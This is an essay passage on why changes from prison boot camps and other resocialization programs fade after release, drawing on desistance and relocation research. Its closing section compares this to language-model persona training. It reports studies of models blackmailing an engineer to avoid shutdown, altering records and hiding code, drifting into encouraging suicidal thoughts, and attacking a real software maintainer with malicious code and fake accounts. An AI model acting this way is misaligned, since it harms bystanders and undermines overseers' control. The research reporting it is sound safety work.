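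Ray has such a community for four months at boot camp, then loses it when he leaves. His officers called him a leader, but at home his mother hides her purse, and his friends laugh at his haircut and tell stories about the old days. He has nobody to talk to as the person he became, so he gradually stops believing he is that person. This can happen even if neither he nor the camp deceived the other.

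Berger and Luckmann argued from examples and did not test their theory. The prisoners of Chinese thought reform fit it well, since most gave up their captors' beliefs when they were among people who rejected those beliefs. Schein makes much the same point when he says that new beliefs need refreezing. Kelman writes that extreme conversions and thought reform led him to add identification to his theory, because people in these cases really believed what they said, but their beliefs still depended heavily on outside support. Many Synanon members who did well after leaving went to work in other therapeutic communities, where colleagues knew them as recovered addicts.

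The Argentine conscripts are harder for the theory to explain, because they still held more military views decades after leaving the army. Perhaps the many other men their age who had served confirmed those views. But if supporters of the theory can always suppose that someone confirmed a lasting belief, no result could count against it. To test the theory, researchers would have to record whom each person talks to after release and whether those contacts accept the person's new identity, before finding out who relapses.

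If this explanation is right, the change should last at first after Ray leaves, then fade over weeks or months as Ray has less contact with people from the camp. Graduates who go home together, or who join a church or recovery group that takes their reform for granted, should stay changed longer.

### Ray had nothing to be a squad leader of

The camp taught Ray a role, with a rank to earn, drills to perform and officers to salute. A therapeutic community would have given him house jobs and group sessions in which to confront people. Outside, a warehouse supervisor would not want him to shout at colleagues for untidy uniforms, and a flatmate would not put up with a confrontation group. Even if Ray still sees himself as a leader, he has few ways to act like one, and the skills he was proudest of go unused. Berger and Luckmann's theory concerns whether others believe in the new Ray, but he could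 have this problem even if they believed in him completely.

Goffman observed that release often means going from the top of a small world to the bottom of a large one, since it tends to come once an inmate has learned how the institution works and earned some standing there. Jones and Fowles describe his related idea of "disculturation", in which the institution strips a person of the many roles he had outside and leaves him with only the role of inmate. This may make him incapable of normal life when he returns. A good program might therefore do harm if it replaced several ordinary roles with one that existed only inside.

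Kelman saw a similar conflict in group psychotherapy. The features of therapy that most change how patients behave in the sessions may make it harder for them to carry the change into everyday life. A role in a camp might be very effective because it absorbs a person completely, and useless outside for the same reason.

The best evidence for this explanation is that training seems to last when people continue in the role it prepared them for. Army recruits go on to units that expect what basic training taught them, while boot camp graduates do not. Synanon's former members could become staff elsewhere. Job Corps and Youth ChalleNGe taught things that employers wanted, and some of their benefits lasted for years. But these programs differed from boot camps in whom they admitted and what they taught, which weakens the comparison.

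Behaviour can also fall back because the rewards stop, whether or not anyone has lost a role. Wood and Neal (2016) describe a "triangular relapse pattern" in health programs, some of which paid people to lose weight or go to the gym. Healthy behaviour increases during these programs and declines afterwards. The same rise and fall in a boot camp's graduates would therefore be weak evidence that they had gained and lost an identity.

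If Ray fails because he has lost his role, his conduct should worsen almost as soon as he leaves, and a job with clear ranks and duties should help him more than sympathetic company or a new address. It should also help boot camp graduates more than people leaving ordinary prisons, who have no such role to continue.

### Ray changed, and it was not enough

In the last explanation, Ray changed and the change lasted after he came home. He wanted to stop stealing and still does. But he has no money, employers turn him down because of his record, and his old friends keep asking him to join them. Goffman noted that former prisoners and mental patients carry a stigma, which many try to hide. Kelman warns that competing values and the demands of a situation can override even fully internalized behaviour. An arrest is therefore poor evidence that someone's values never changed.

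Suppose that before the camp Ray accepted half of his friends' invitations to steal, and that he now refuses 95 percent of them. Even after this very large change, he will probably commit at least one burglary in his first 12 weeks at home if he gets two invitations a week. His chance of refusing all 24 is 0.95 to the 24th power, or about 29 percent. With only six invitations, it would be about 74 percent.

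The old Ray would have committed about 12 burglaries in those 12 weeks and the new Ray about 1.2, but a study that recorded only whether each man reoffended would miss most of the difference. Thorn Cross roughly fits this pattern. By one account, its men were about as likely as the controls to be reconvicted within ten years but had fewer convictions each. In the LEAD trial, however, the boot camp neither delayed the first arrest nor lowered the average number of arrests, so there is little sign of even a partial change.

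Natural experiments that changed where people lived after release provide stronger evidence about how much surroundings matter. However, a move can help even if no program had changed the person. If it helps untreated prisoners just as much, the benefit is not evidence that their old surroundings would have undone a reformed identity. Trials of temporary jobs and other help with re-entry have mostly had disappointing results, which suggests either that poverty is not the main obstacle or that the help was too small to overcome it.

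### Which follow-up result would favour each explanation?

Ray's arrest fits all five explanations, and so would more arrests like it. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know when graduates relapsed, under what conditions, and what they thought between leaving and relapsing. For each explanation, the table lists a result that would favour it and a way selection could produce the same result.

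| Explanation | Follow-up result that would favour it | How selection could mimic it |
|---|---|---|
| Ray only looked changed | Inmates behave no better when they think staff can't see them, and graduates offend as much as the comparison group from the first month | Judges send worse risks to the camp, which hides a real benefit |
| He learned to behave in one place | Graduates do worse at home than in an unfamiliar town, with similar money and company in both | The most determined graduates choose to move away |
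| Nobody confirmed the new identity | The benefit lasts among graduates who stay in touch with people who see them as reformed, and fades among the rest | Graduates who are doing badly avoid people who would be disappointed in them |
| The role had no counterpart | Graduates with a similar role outside keep the change, and the others lose it at once | Employers and program directors hire the most reliable graduates |
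| Outside pressure overpowered a real change | Graduates' values stay changed at home and they offend less often, but they relapse when they run out of money or meet old friends | People who are already returning to crime leave their jobs and look up old friends |

The timing of failure gives some indication of its cause. Boot camps on average showed no benefit even at the first measurement after release, as one would expect if inmates were pretending, if their learning depended on the camp or if they had lost their role. The benefits of Amity and Thorn Cross seem to have shrunk over several years, which better fits a gradual loss of confirmation or the accumulated effect of outside pressure. Different explanations may therefore hold for different programs. But a first follow-up at 12 months can't distinguish a change that ended on release from one that lasted six weeks, and even a lack of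 confirmation might undo a change within six weeks.

Selection alone can create a convincing pattern. Suppose 100 people graduate from a camp that has no effect. Of the 40 with stable families, 20 percent would reoffend, compared with 60 percent of the 60 without. Thirty of the first group and 15 of the second stay in touch with a mentor from the camp. About 33 percent of the graduates who stay in touch would then reoffend, compared with about 53 percent of those who don't, even if the mentors made no difference.

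| Invented graduates | Stable families | Unstable families | Total | Reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in touch with a mentor | 30 | 15 | 45 | 15 (33%) |
| Lose touch | 10 | 45 | 55 | 29 (53%) |

Neither the camp nor the mentors made any difference, but someone who saw only the totals might conclude that mentors had sustained a new identity. Randomly assigning graduates to mentors would remove this bias.

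### Few studies measure identity

All five explanations are about what happened to Ray's new identity, but hardly any of the trials tested whether participants had one, and records of arrests or drug use can't show whether they did. The health programs of Wood and Neal produced temporary changes without trying to give anyone a new identity. Boot camps may have done the same, in which case there would be no lost identity to explain.

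The closest measures of identity in the boot camp research are attitude questionnaires, which inmates mostly filled in before release. Zhang's team questioned graduates a year later, but asked about matters such as self-esteem and attitudes to authority. These are not the same as identity, since someone can have high self-esteem and still see himself as a burglar.

Kelman's experiment suggests a better method. Researchers could ask Ray to describe himself in a questionnaire that the camp's officers will read, and again in an anonymous one that mentions the camp. Several months after his release, they could ask him the same questions at home, in an unrelated survey that does not mention the camp. If he sounds reformed only to the officers, he was complying. If he also sounds reformed in the anonymous questionnaire but not at home, his new identity depended on his ties to the camp. If he sounds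 reformed in all three and police still arrest him, outside pressure becomes a more likely explanation. Researchers would still need to assign men randomly to the camp or an ordinary prison, because some who sound reformed at home would have matured just as much in prison.

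## Does lasting change depend on a new identity or on new surroundings?

If life at home undid Ray's reform, moving people elsewhere should improve their behaviour even without any attempt to reform them. Researchers had two chances to test this, after the American withdrawal from Vietnam and after Hurricane Katrina.

### Soldiers who left heroin behind in Vietnam

In 1971, two US congressmen returned from Vietnam and claimed that 10 to 15 percent of the servicemen there were addicted to heroin. President Nixon feared that the addicted men would bring the problem home. On the advice of Jerome Jaffe, the head of Nixon's new drug office, the military tested servicemen's urine before they left Vietnam. Those who tested positive for opiates had to go through detoxification, which delayed their return by two weeks. Jaffe also asked the researcher Lee Robins to find out what happened to the men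 afterwards.

*Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) describes how Robins and her colleagues picked 450 enlisted men at random from those who returned in September 1971, and another 450 from those who had tested positive that month. Interviewers reached 95 percent of the men 8 to 12 months later and collected urine samples from 92 percent. The urine results generally matched what the men said about their drug use.

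In the random sample, 34 percent had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20 percent had used opiates heavily enough to have withdrawal symptoms for at least two days. Since coming home, 10 percent had used heroin, and just under 1 percent had become addicted again.

That 1 percent is a share of all the men who returned. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* gives the figure as a share of those who had been addicted in Vietnam, which is about 5 percent. In American follow-up studies of the time, more than 90 percent of treated heroin addicts went back to the drug within a year. Comparing 5 percent with 90 exaggerates the difference, because using heroin again is not the same as becoming addicted again. In their three-year follow-up, Robins and colleagues found that only about one in eight of the men addicted in Vietnam had become addicted at home. About half had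 used heroin at home, which is still well below 90 percent.

Treatment explains little of the result, although an article on Points, a site about the history of drugs, gives some of the credit to the treatment veterans could get immediately. Very few of the men who became addicted again sought treatment, and those who did relapsed about as often as patients at the federal hospital in Lexington.

Price and disapproval probably explain more of why the men stayed away from heroin after they returned. Heroin in Vietnam was about 90 percent pure and cost about $6 a day. At home, a $20 street bag was about 10 percent pure. Injecting was the most efficient way to use heroin that weak, and most of the men had only smoked or sniffed it. Most said heroin was easy to get where they lived, but they stayed away from it because they feared addiction, illness and arrest, and because their friends and families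 strongly disapproved.

These are ordinary deterrents, unlike the link between a place and a habit that revived lever pressing in Bouton's rats. The veterans' return was also nearly the reverse of a prisoner's release. Few of them had been addicted before the war, so they were returning to a place where they had lived without heroin, while a prisoner usually returns to the place where he used to offend.

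Most of the men were also unlike the addicts in American clinics. Only 9 percent of those who used heroin in Vietnam injected it, and most used it less than daily and for less than a year. Those who became addicted again had typically used opiates and other illegal drugs before the war and injected heroin during it. New surroundings therefore did the least for the men most like ordinary patients. Consistent with this, *The impact of Vietnam service on heroin-addicted veterans*, a study of veterans who needed treatment, found that those who had served in Vietnam had much the same course of treatment over five years as those who had served elsewhere.

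The men kept using cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates at about the same rates as in Vietnam. By the three-year follow-up, more than a third were drinking heavily enough to cause serious problems. This was especially common among men who had used heroin in Vietnam.

Going home may also have changed how the men saw themselves. They had been young soldiers in an unpopular war, and now they were civilians with families and jobs. A survey of drug use can't separate the effect of that change from the effects of a different heroin price or different people around them. The study does show that many people can give up heroin without a program meant to give them a new identity.

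### Parolees who could not go home to New Orleans

David Kirk, a sociologist at Oxford, asked whether a change of place could also help people leaving prison. He told an audience at the National Institute of Justice that the idea came partly from an older study of former offenders, some of whom had said it was important to leave the old neighbourhood.

Comparing prisoners who move away after release with those who go home would be misleading, because those who move may have more money or be more determined to change. Kirk avoided this problem in *A Natural Experiment on Residential Change and Recidivism* (2009) by using Hurricane Katrina, which flooded much of New Orleans in August 2005. Normally, about 75 percent of prisoners from the New Orleans area return to their home parish (Louisiana's version of a county) after release. After the storm, many had to live elsewhere because their old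 homes were in ruins.

The storm worked like a draft lottery because it changed where people lived but not what kind of people were due for release. Kirk (2023, *Rental Assistance and a Fresh Start to Spur Criminal Desistance*) reports that people who moved away were 13 percentage points less likely to return to prison within eight years of release. By comparison, Amity's advantage over its control group was less than 8 points after five years. Both figures are cumulative, so most of the benefit of moving could have come early, but later returns to prison did not cancel it.

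This estimate rests on the questionable assumption that the storm affected returns to prison only by moving people. Katrina also disrupted policing, the courts and the job market. People who settled in another parish came under different parole officers, who may have been slower to send them back to prison for a violation. The estimate also covers only people whom the storm kept away, not those who would have moved anyway.

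Moving may also have helped by separating parolees from one another, not just from their own pasts. Parolees in New Orleans had lived close to many other parolees, and the storm scattered them around the state. Pacific Standard's *Start Sending Parolees to New Neighborhoods* gives the example of a community of 200,000 where 20 percent of released prisoners reoffend within a year, and where 200 additional parolees would raise that rate to 22.2 percent. If concentration has this effect, a state that sent all its parolees to the same new town would recreate part of the problem.

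Short moves seem to do less. Moving to Opportunity, a federal housing experiment, helped families leave poor neighbourhoods but made no significant difference to arrests or imprisonment. Kirk suggests that most of the families did not move far enough to lose touch with their old associates. He also cites a study in which Chicago teenagers who moved within the city became more likely to commit violence, while those who left the city became less likely to do so. But their families had chosen where to go, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

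### The Maryland housing experiment

Kirk then tried to directly test the effect of moving. In 2015 and 2016, his pilot program in Maryland recruited 30 men from four prisons and offered 14 of them, chosen at random, six months' free rent about 40 miles from their old homes. Men from Baltimore could use it only in Prince George's County, which borders Washington, and vice versa, so that neither place would end up with more parolees than before. The other men got free rent in their home area in 2015 and none in 2016.

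| Year and offer | Men | Used the free housing | Rearrested within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, free rent in a new area | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2015, free rent in the home area | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 2016, free rent in a new area | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 2016, no free rent | 7 | 0 | 4 |

Only the 2015 comparison isolates the effect of moving, and it can't show whether moving reduced rearrests, because police rearrested nobody in either group. Free housing may have helped both groups. Many of the men were also past the age at which people commit most crimes, and the median age of those who stayed in their home area was 46.

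The 2016 comparison does not separate the effect of moving from the effect of free rent. Police rearrested two of the eight men offered housing in a new area (25 percent) and four of the seven men in the comparison group (57 percent). By an exact calculation, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the men offered housing about 23 percent of the time. Only four of the eight used the housing, and police rearrested one of them and one of the four who did not. The pilot therefore provides no evidence that moving itself reduced rearrests. Free housing alone is not certain to reduce crime either, since halfway houses on average have not.

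Kirk's team also interviewed some of the men. Eddie, who got no housing, spent his first day out at his father's house, in an area where he had often committed crimes. He found a party there, with many of his old acquaintances from the neighbourhood. Within two weeks, friends were offering him drugs to use and to sell. He told them he had to refuse because he had urine tests twice a week. Police soon arrested him again.

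Randy, 24, moved from Prince George's County to Baltimore and cut off nearly everyone except his family. When one old friend offered to get him into drug dealing, he refused. His case fits either explanation, because he had left his old surroundings and also decided that his old friendships were unhealthy. Eddie had done neither, since the reason he gave his friends would no longer have applied once the urine tests ended.

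### Students who kept their new politics

Some of the best long-term evidence on changed beliefs comes from Bennington, a small women's college in Vermont where the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb began teaching in 1934. Converse (1994), in *Theodore Mead Newcomb*, describes students from genteel and often deeply conservative families who arrived during the Depression, when radical reform was attracting wide interest. The faculty was mostly liberal. Newcomb reported in *Personality and Social Change* (1943) that 62 percent of first-year students favoured the Republican presidential candidate in 1936, compared with 15 percent of juniors and seniors.

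Conservative students may have been more likely to leave, which would exaggerate that gap. But Newcomb also followed the same students through college and found that they became steadily more liberal. Those most involved in college life and most respected by other students changed the most. Bennington had some features of a resocialization program, such as isolation and the influence of older members, but students chose to attend and could leave, and conservatives faced no punishment.

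Newcomb studied the same women again around 1960, when they were middle-aged. Converse calls the stability of their attitudes impressive, and says it was as clear among the women whom college had converted as among those who had arrived as liberals. The converts' stability counts against the view that what people learn later is always more fragile. *Persistence and Change* (Newcomb and colleagues, 1967) reported that about 60 percent of the women had preferred Kennedy to Nixon in 1960, roughly twice the share among similar women from comparable colleges. *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb, 1991) followed the women to 1984, when 73 percent preferred Walter Mondale, the Democrat, to Ronald Reagan, compared with about 26 percent of other women of similar age and education.

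Newcomb thought the women had kept their views partly by living among people who shared them. Those who were still liberal in 1960 tended to have liberal husbands and friends, while those who had drifted back towards conservatism tended to have conservative ones. On this reading, the women still had what Berger and Luckmann call a plausibility structure, a social setting that sustains a person's beliefs, long after they left Bennington.

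Another explanation is that liberal women chose liberal company. Davis and Rusbult (2001) summarize research showing that friends and romantic partners are more alike than chance would predict, and that people are more attracted to those who resemble them. Their own experiments examine how partners' attitudes tend to move closer once they are together. Because both processes occur, liberal wives having liberal husbands doesn't show how much of the women's stability the husbands caused.

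It would be better to compare women who were equally liberal at graduation and see whether those who married conservatives later moved to the right. Even that would leave some doubt, because a woman who was already becoming less liberal at 25 might have married a conservative for that reason.

The sociologist Doug McAdam had a better comparison group for *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (1989). He compared 212 people who took part in Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, with 118 who had submitted similar applications but did not go. Those who went were still more politically active two decades later. In the years just after the campaign, the most active were those who had kept in touch with other volunteers. Because both groups had applied, selection is a weaker explanation for the lasting difference, though whatever kept some applicants at home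 may also have affected their later activism. The comparison doesn't show whether contact kept volunteers active, since activists have more reason than other people to keep in touch with old comrades.

If the Bennington women chose their company, that choice may be how the change lasted. They had the money and education to decide where they lived and whom they saw. A man leaving prison may hold his new views just as sincerely but have to sleep on a friend's sofa, with less choice about where he lives and whom he sees.

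### Two accounts of how people stop offending

Criminologists call the process of giving up crime "desistance." Robert Sampson and John Laub developed the best-known account of desistance that stresses surroundings, using records of 500 delinquent Boston boys whom Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck first studied around 1940. For *Shared Beginnings, Divergent Lives* (2003), Laub and Sampson followed the men's criminal records to age 70 and interviewed 52 of them.

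John Laub and Robert Sampson concluded that the men they studied mostly stopped offending after turning points such as a steady job, a good marriage or military service. A job or a marriage took a man away from his old friends, filled his evenings, gave him a boss or spouse who noticed what he did, and gave him something to lose. He did not have to decide to become a different person. Many of the men stopped "by default", and by the time they thought about it, they had too much invested in their new lives to go back.

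The evidence on marriage is fairly strong for research without random assignment. Sampson, Laub and Wimer (2006) compared periods when each man was married with periods when he was not, and found that his odds of committing a crime were about 35 percent lower while he was married. If he would otherwise offend in 30 of every 100 months, he would offend in about 22 while married. Comparing each man with himself rules out fixed differences between men, such as a difficult childhood. But a man may marry when he is already settling down.

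Others think a changed view of oneself has to come before the new job or marriage, or at least accompany it. For *Making Good* (2001), Shadd Maruna interviewed people in Liverpool with long criminal records and compared the life stories of about 30 who were giving up crime with those of about 20 who were still committing it. The two groups had similar backgrounds and faced similar obstacles, so their surroundings did not obviously explain why only some had stopped.

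The people who were still offending thought that poverty, addiction or their upbringing had doomed them to crime, which many did not much enjoy. Those who were stopping described a good "real me" who had been there all along. They tended to blame their past crimes on bad circumstances, to believe that they now controlled their future, and to want to give something back, for example by counselling young offenders.

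Most resocialization programs try to produce a different story, in which people condemn their old selves and build new ones. A confrontation group would probably attack talk of bad circumstances as an excuse. If Maruna is right, the group may be trying to get rid of a story that helps people stop offending. But he interviewed people after they had begun to change, so their success may have produced the hopeful stories.

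Peggy Giordano, Stephen Cernkovich and Jennifer Rudolph (2002) took a middle position, based on a long-term follow-up of women and men who had been in Ohio's institutions for delinquents as teenagers. Neither attachment to a spouse nor a stable job was strongly related to whether the women or the men stopped offending. They argue that people first have to become open to change, then take hold of a "hook" such as a job, a child or a religion, which helps them imagine a new self. Finally, they stop seeing crime as attractive. On this account, the same job can change one person but not another.

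Ray Paternoster and Shawn Bushway (2009) argue that a change in identity comes first. In their account, a man treats each arrest or breakup as bad luck until he begins to connect them and sees what he is likely to become, perhaps an old man dying in prison. Fear of this future self makes him decide to change, and the theory predicts that he will look for legal work and new friends only after that decision. Unlike Maruna's theory, this one starts from a self the man wants to avoid.

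### Which change comes first?

The timing of jobs fits that prediction better than the idea that a job is a turning point. Torbjørn Skardhamar and Jukka Savolainen (2014) studied 783 Norwegian men with repeated offences who had found stable work. Most had stopped offending before they started the job, and their offending fell no further afterwards. Fewer than 2 percent were still actively offending when they found work and then sharply reduced their offending. But employers may prefer men who have already stopped, and the Norwegian records contain nothing about identity. The men could have stopped because they were getting older or had found a partner.

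Thomas LeBel, Ros Burnett, Maruna and Bushway (2008) analysed interviews with 130 repeat property offenders in England who were about to leave prison, then followed their convictions for ten years. Men with more hopeful and law-abiding views of themselves had fewer problems with things like work and housing after release, and were less likely to be convicted again. Those problems also independently predicted reconviction. Success outside could not have caused the men's views, since they held them before release, but the prospect of success could have, because a man with a job and a loving wife waiting for him has good reason to feel hopeful.

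Nearly two decades after the release of the Delaware prison cohort in which researchers had tested the KEY and CREST programs, Paternoster, Ronet Bachman and colleagues followed up with several hundred of its members. Many of those who had given up drugs and crime said they had first come to see themselves differently. Identity theory predicts this order, but people looking back over twenty years may remember a gradual change as having started with a decision.

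Jennifer Copp, Giordano and colleagues (2020) followed young people in Toledo, Ohio, from adolescence into adulthood. Declines in offending were related to changes in their relationships with their parents, in their friends and in how they saw themselves. This is good evidence that identity and relationships both matter, but weaker evidence about which changes first. They may change together in small steps. For example, a man who turns down one invitation to steal may begin to see himself as someone who refuses, and his friends may begin to ask him less often.

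The surroundings account doesn't easily explain why people in the same neighbourhood, or with the same kind of job, turn out so differently. It also doesn't easily explain why trials of temporary work for former prisoners have mostly been disappointing, although a temporary job may give a man too little to lose. The results for the soldiers and for the people Katrina displaced are harder to explain with identity theories. Nobody selected the displaced for their wish to change, yet fewer of them went back to prison. Identity theories are also harder to test, because when a man relapses, anyone can say he never really saw himself differently.

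Current evidence that new surroundings cause change is stronger than the evidence that a new identity does, because a hurricane created a natural experiment in relocation and no comparable experiment exists for identity. But the measured effect of moving is an average, and identity may explain which people make use of a new place and which people arrange to move there at all.

Sampson and Laub's account implies that where people live, what work they do and who they spend time with matter most after they leave an institution. It would make sense to arrange these before release, far enough away that old friends can't easily visit, and to fund them even at the expense of lectures and drill. If Paternoster and Bushway are right, the same help will be most valuable to people who have just decided to stop offending and wasted on those who haven't yet decided. An institution can't make that decision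 for them, though it can avoid hindering it.

Public rules often get in the way of moving. Pierre, another man in Kirk's pilot, came from Prince George's County and was not assigned free rent. He was willing to live elsewhere and applied to a transitional housing program in Baltimore, but he said it turned him away because he was not from the city. He went back to Prince George's County, stayed with old friends for a few days at a time, and could not find work. Police arrested him on drug charges about six weeks after his release.

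## Do the trained characters of language models hold in settings unlike their training?

Developers of language models face a similar problem. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing, which lets it imitate many kinds of character. Developers then train it to play one of them, usually a helpful and honest assistant, by giving it examples to copy and rewarding some responses over others. Its trained character, or persona, is the stable manner, values and self-description that result. Much of this training has used short chats. After release, the model may talk to someone for hours, deal with confused or hostile users, or work alone on a long task with tools such as a web browser.

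Comparing this training to a boot camp is only an analogy, but researchers have made related comparisons. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compare superficial role-play to an actor's onstage performance and a deeply trained character to the actor's offstage behaviour. *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation for Role-Playing Agents* (2026) cites Goffman for the idea that people continually enact a persona through dialogue.

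Researchers can test whether conduct a model learned in one setting appears in another, which is a direct counterpart to transfer in people. Fading over months has no direct counterpart, because a released model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed. The same input should therefore produce good conduct as often months later as it did at release. The nearest equivalents to fading are drift within a long conversation and later retraining.

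### Staying in character under pressure

Maiya and colleagues trained three small models to take on 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and secretly malicious ones. For each character, they wrote about ten first-person statements of its traits. A larger model answered questions using these statements, and the researchers trained the small models to answer more like the larger model and less like they had before. Each small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, which the researchers used for further training.

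To test how deep the change went, the researchers gave the models 500 requests, pairing each with eight different instructions to drop any role-play. A separate program then predicted which character had written each response. On average, the trained characters remained easier to recognize than those created with written instructions alone, which the models often dropped to respond as a generic helpful assistant.

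In another test, the original model answered first and the trained one had to continue the answer. The program's accuracy score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for two of the models and 0.86 for the third. Without the self-written material, the scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.84.

The characters carried over to conversations designed to break them, but mostly as a way of speaking. A model can stay sarcastic even if its values have little effect on what it does. The tests also included no autonomous work.

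### From chat to autonomous work

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested models in fictional scenarios where they could achieve their goals only by causing harm. Models from several developers sometimes acted harmfully, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude models did this. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. This was enough when people used models mainly for chat, but not for autonomous work. The researchers think that where the safety training left a gap, the model fell back on what it had first learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one scenario, the model behaved worse when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

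As with Bouton's rats, what the model learned later seems to depend more on its setting than what it learned first.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it chose a harmful action in three fictional scenarios.

| Extra training | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 15% |
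| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with explanations | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of chats advising users on the users' own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone made little difference, even though the examples closely resembled the test. The advice chats are the best evidence of transfer, because the AI in them had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own. The model trained on them also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The rate of harmful choices was 19 percent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of Claude's intended character.

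Training a model on near-copies of a test can also improve its score more than its character. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost stopped blackmailing people in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained that way. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Two other remedies helped. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. This training was meant to change what the model expected of AIs before it learned to be an assistant. Prisons have no equivalent, because they cannot change an inmate's upbringing. The second remedy was to add tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety chats. Conduct in the autonomous scenarios then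 improved slightly faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

Models trained on the documents still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this difference remained in Opus 4.5. Similarly, an inmate can describe a program's ideal graduate without seeing himself as one.

These results come from a developer testing its own models on a limited set of scenarios. Later case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describe new failures in simulated work, such as altering records and hiding a code change.

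### Which habits stay where the model learned them?

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, suggest why only some training spreads. They trained two small models in four habits, including praising users' wrong answers, cheating on programming tests and mentioning goblins. They taught each habit under 15 standing instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or a request to play a particular character. This produced 120 trained versions, which they then tested under other instructions.

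A habit tended to spread when the model's internal state under the training instruction was close to its state with no instruction. When the instruction evoked a more distant character, the habit tended to stay with that character. The distance between the two states correlated with how narrowly the habit was confined, at 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

The researchers also changed the distance directly. They first trained a model to respond to a "playful" instruction much as it normally would, then taught it the habits under that instruction. This first step reduced how much higher the rate of flattery was under the training instruction than under others, from 26 percentage points to 5.6. It also eliminated the gap for cheating, but the gap for goblins shrank only from 61.9 to 51.3 points.

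If people worked the same way, a camp would do better to teach habits to someone who still felt like his ordinary self than to someone who felt like a squad leader with a shaved head. But mentioning goblins is very different from giving up burglary, and these experiments can't show that people work this way.

Broad transfer is sometimes undesirable because bad habits spread too. Zhao and colleagues found that penalizing a model during training for departing from its usual persona cut cheating from 42–55 percent to at most 0.2 percent and preserved the gains in accuracy.

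### Drift in long conversations

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied drift in three openly available models. They recorded each model's internal activity while it played 275 roles and while it behaved normally. They used the difference to measure how assistant-like the model's state was at any moment. Other models then played users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each type of topic.

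The models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In one conversation, a model ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

This apparent fading looks more like a failure of transfer. The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next response fell on the scale, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous response. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. The character may be responding to increasingly unusual messages more than wearing out. A better test would be to ask an ordinary coding question late in an emotional conversation and see whether the model returns to normal.

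Models that had drifted further from the assistant character were moderately more likely to answer a harmful request, but drift does not always lead to harm. The role also mattered. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but models gave more harmful answers when playing the demon.

Lu and colleagues also tried a remedy that stops a model's internal activity from moving too far from the assistant character. In two models, it cut harmful responses by nearly 60 percent when requests used a role to get around safety training, and it did not lower overall performance on four tests of ability. They chose the best of many settings, so the result may somewhat overstate the benefit. The method is closer to constant supervision than to a lasting change of character, because it has to operate throughout the conversation.

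Practice in longer conversations may help as well. *OSPD* (2026) measured how consistently models played fictional characters. After ordinary training on examples, the score fell from 82 at 10 turns to 60 at 60 turns. With a method that included practice in 40-turn conversations, it fell only from 88.2 to 83.

Unusual users pose a similar problem. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) tested customer-service agents trained with a standard simulated customer. The agents got modestly better at serving that kind of customer but barely improved with sceptical, impatient, confused or incoherent ones. The study measured only whether the agents completed the task, so it doesn't show whether they kept their character.

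### An attack the model called harmful

A serious failure occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. AISI gave the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to an outsider's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

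The model had described the maintainer as part of the exercise. To test whether this mistake explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, restarted the model from just before it submitted the code, using simulated tools. To its summary of the work so far, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some restarts they let the model continue, and in others they asked it about the maintainer.

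With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

The effect of the ban shows that the model could usually stop. But the judgement it gave when asked did not carry over into the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training may have generalized less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they didn't have enough information about the training to check.

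They also found signs of what they call motivated reasoning. The model often treated ordinary facts, such as the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, as evidence that the maintainer was simulated. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported that conclusion, which would allow the attack to go ahead. In many other runs, the model's reasoning did not mention harm.

Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since just three models showed a clear mismatch between answers and conduct when asked only whether the maintainer was real.

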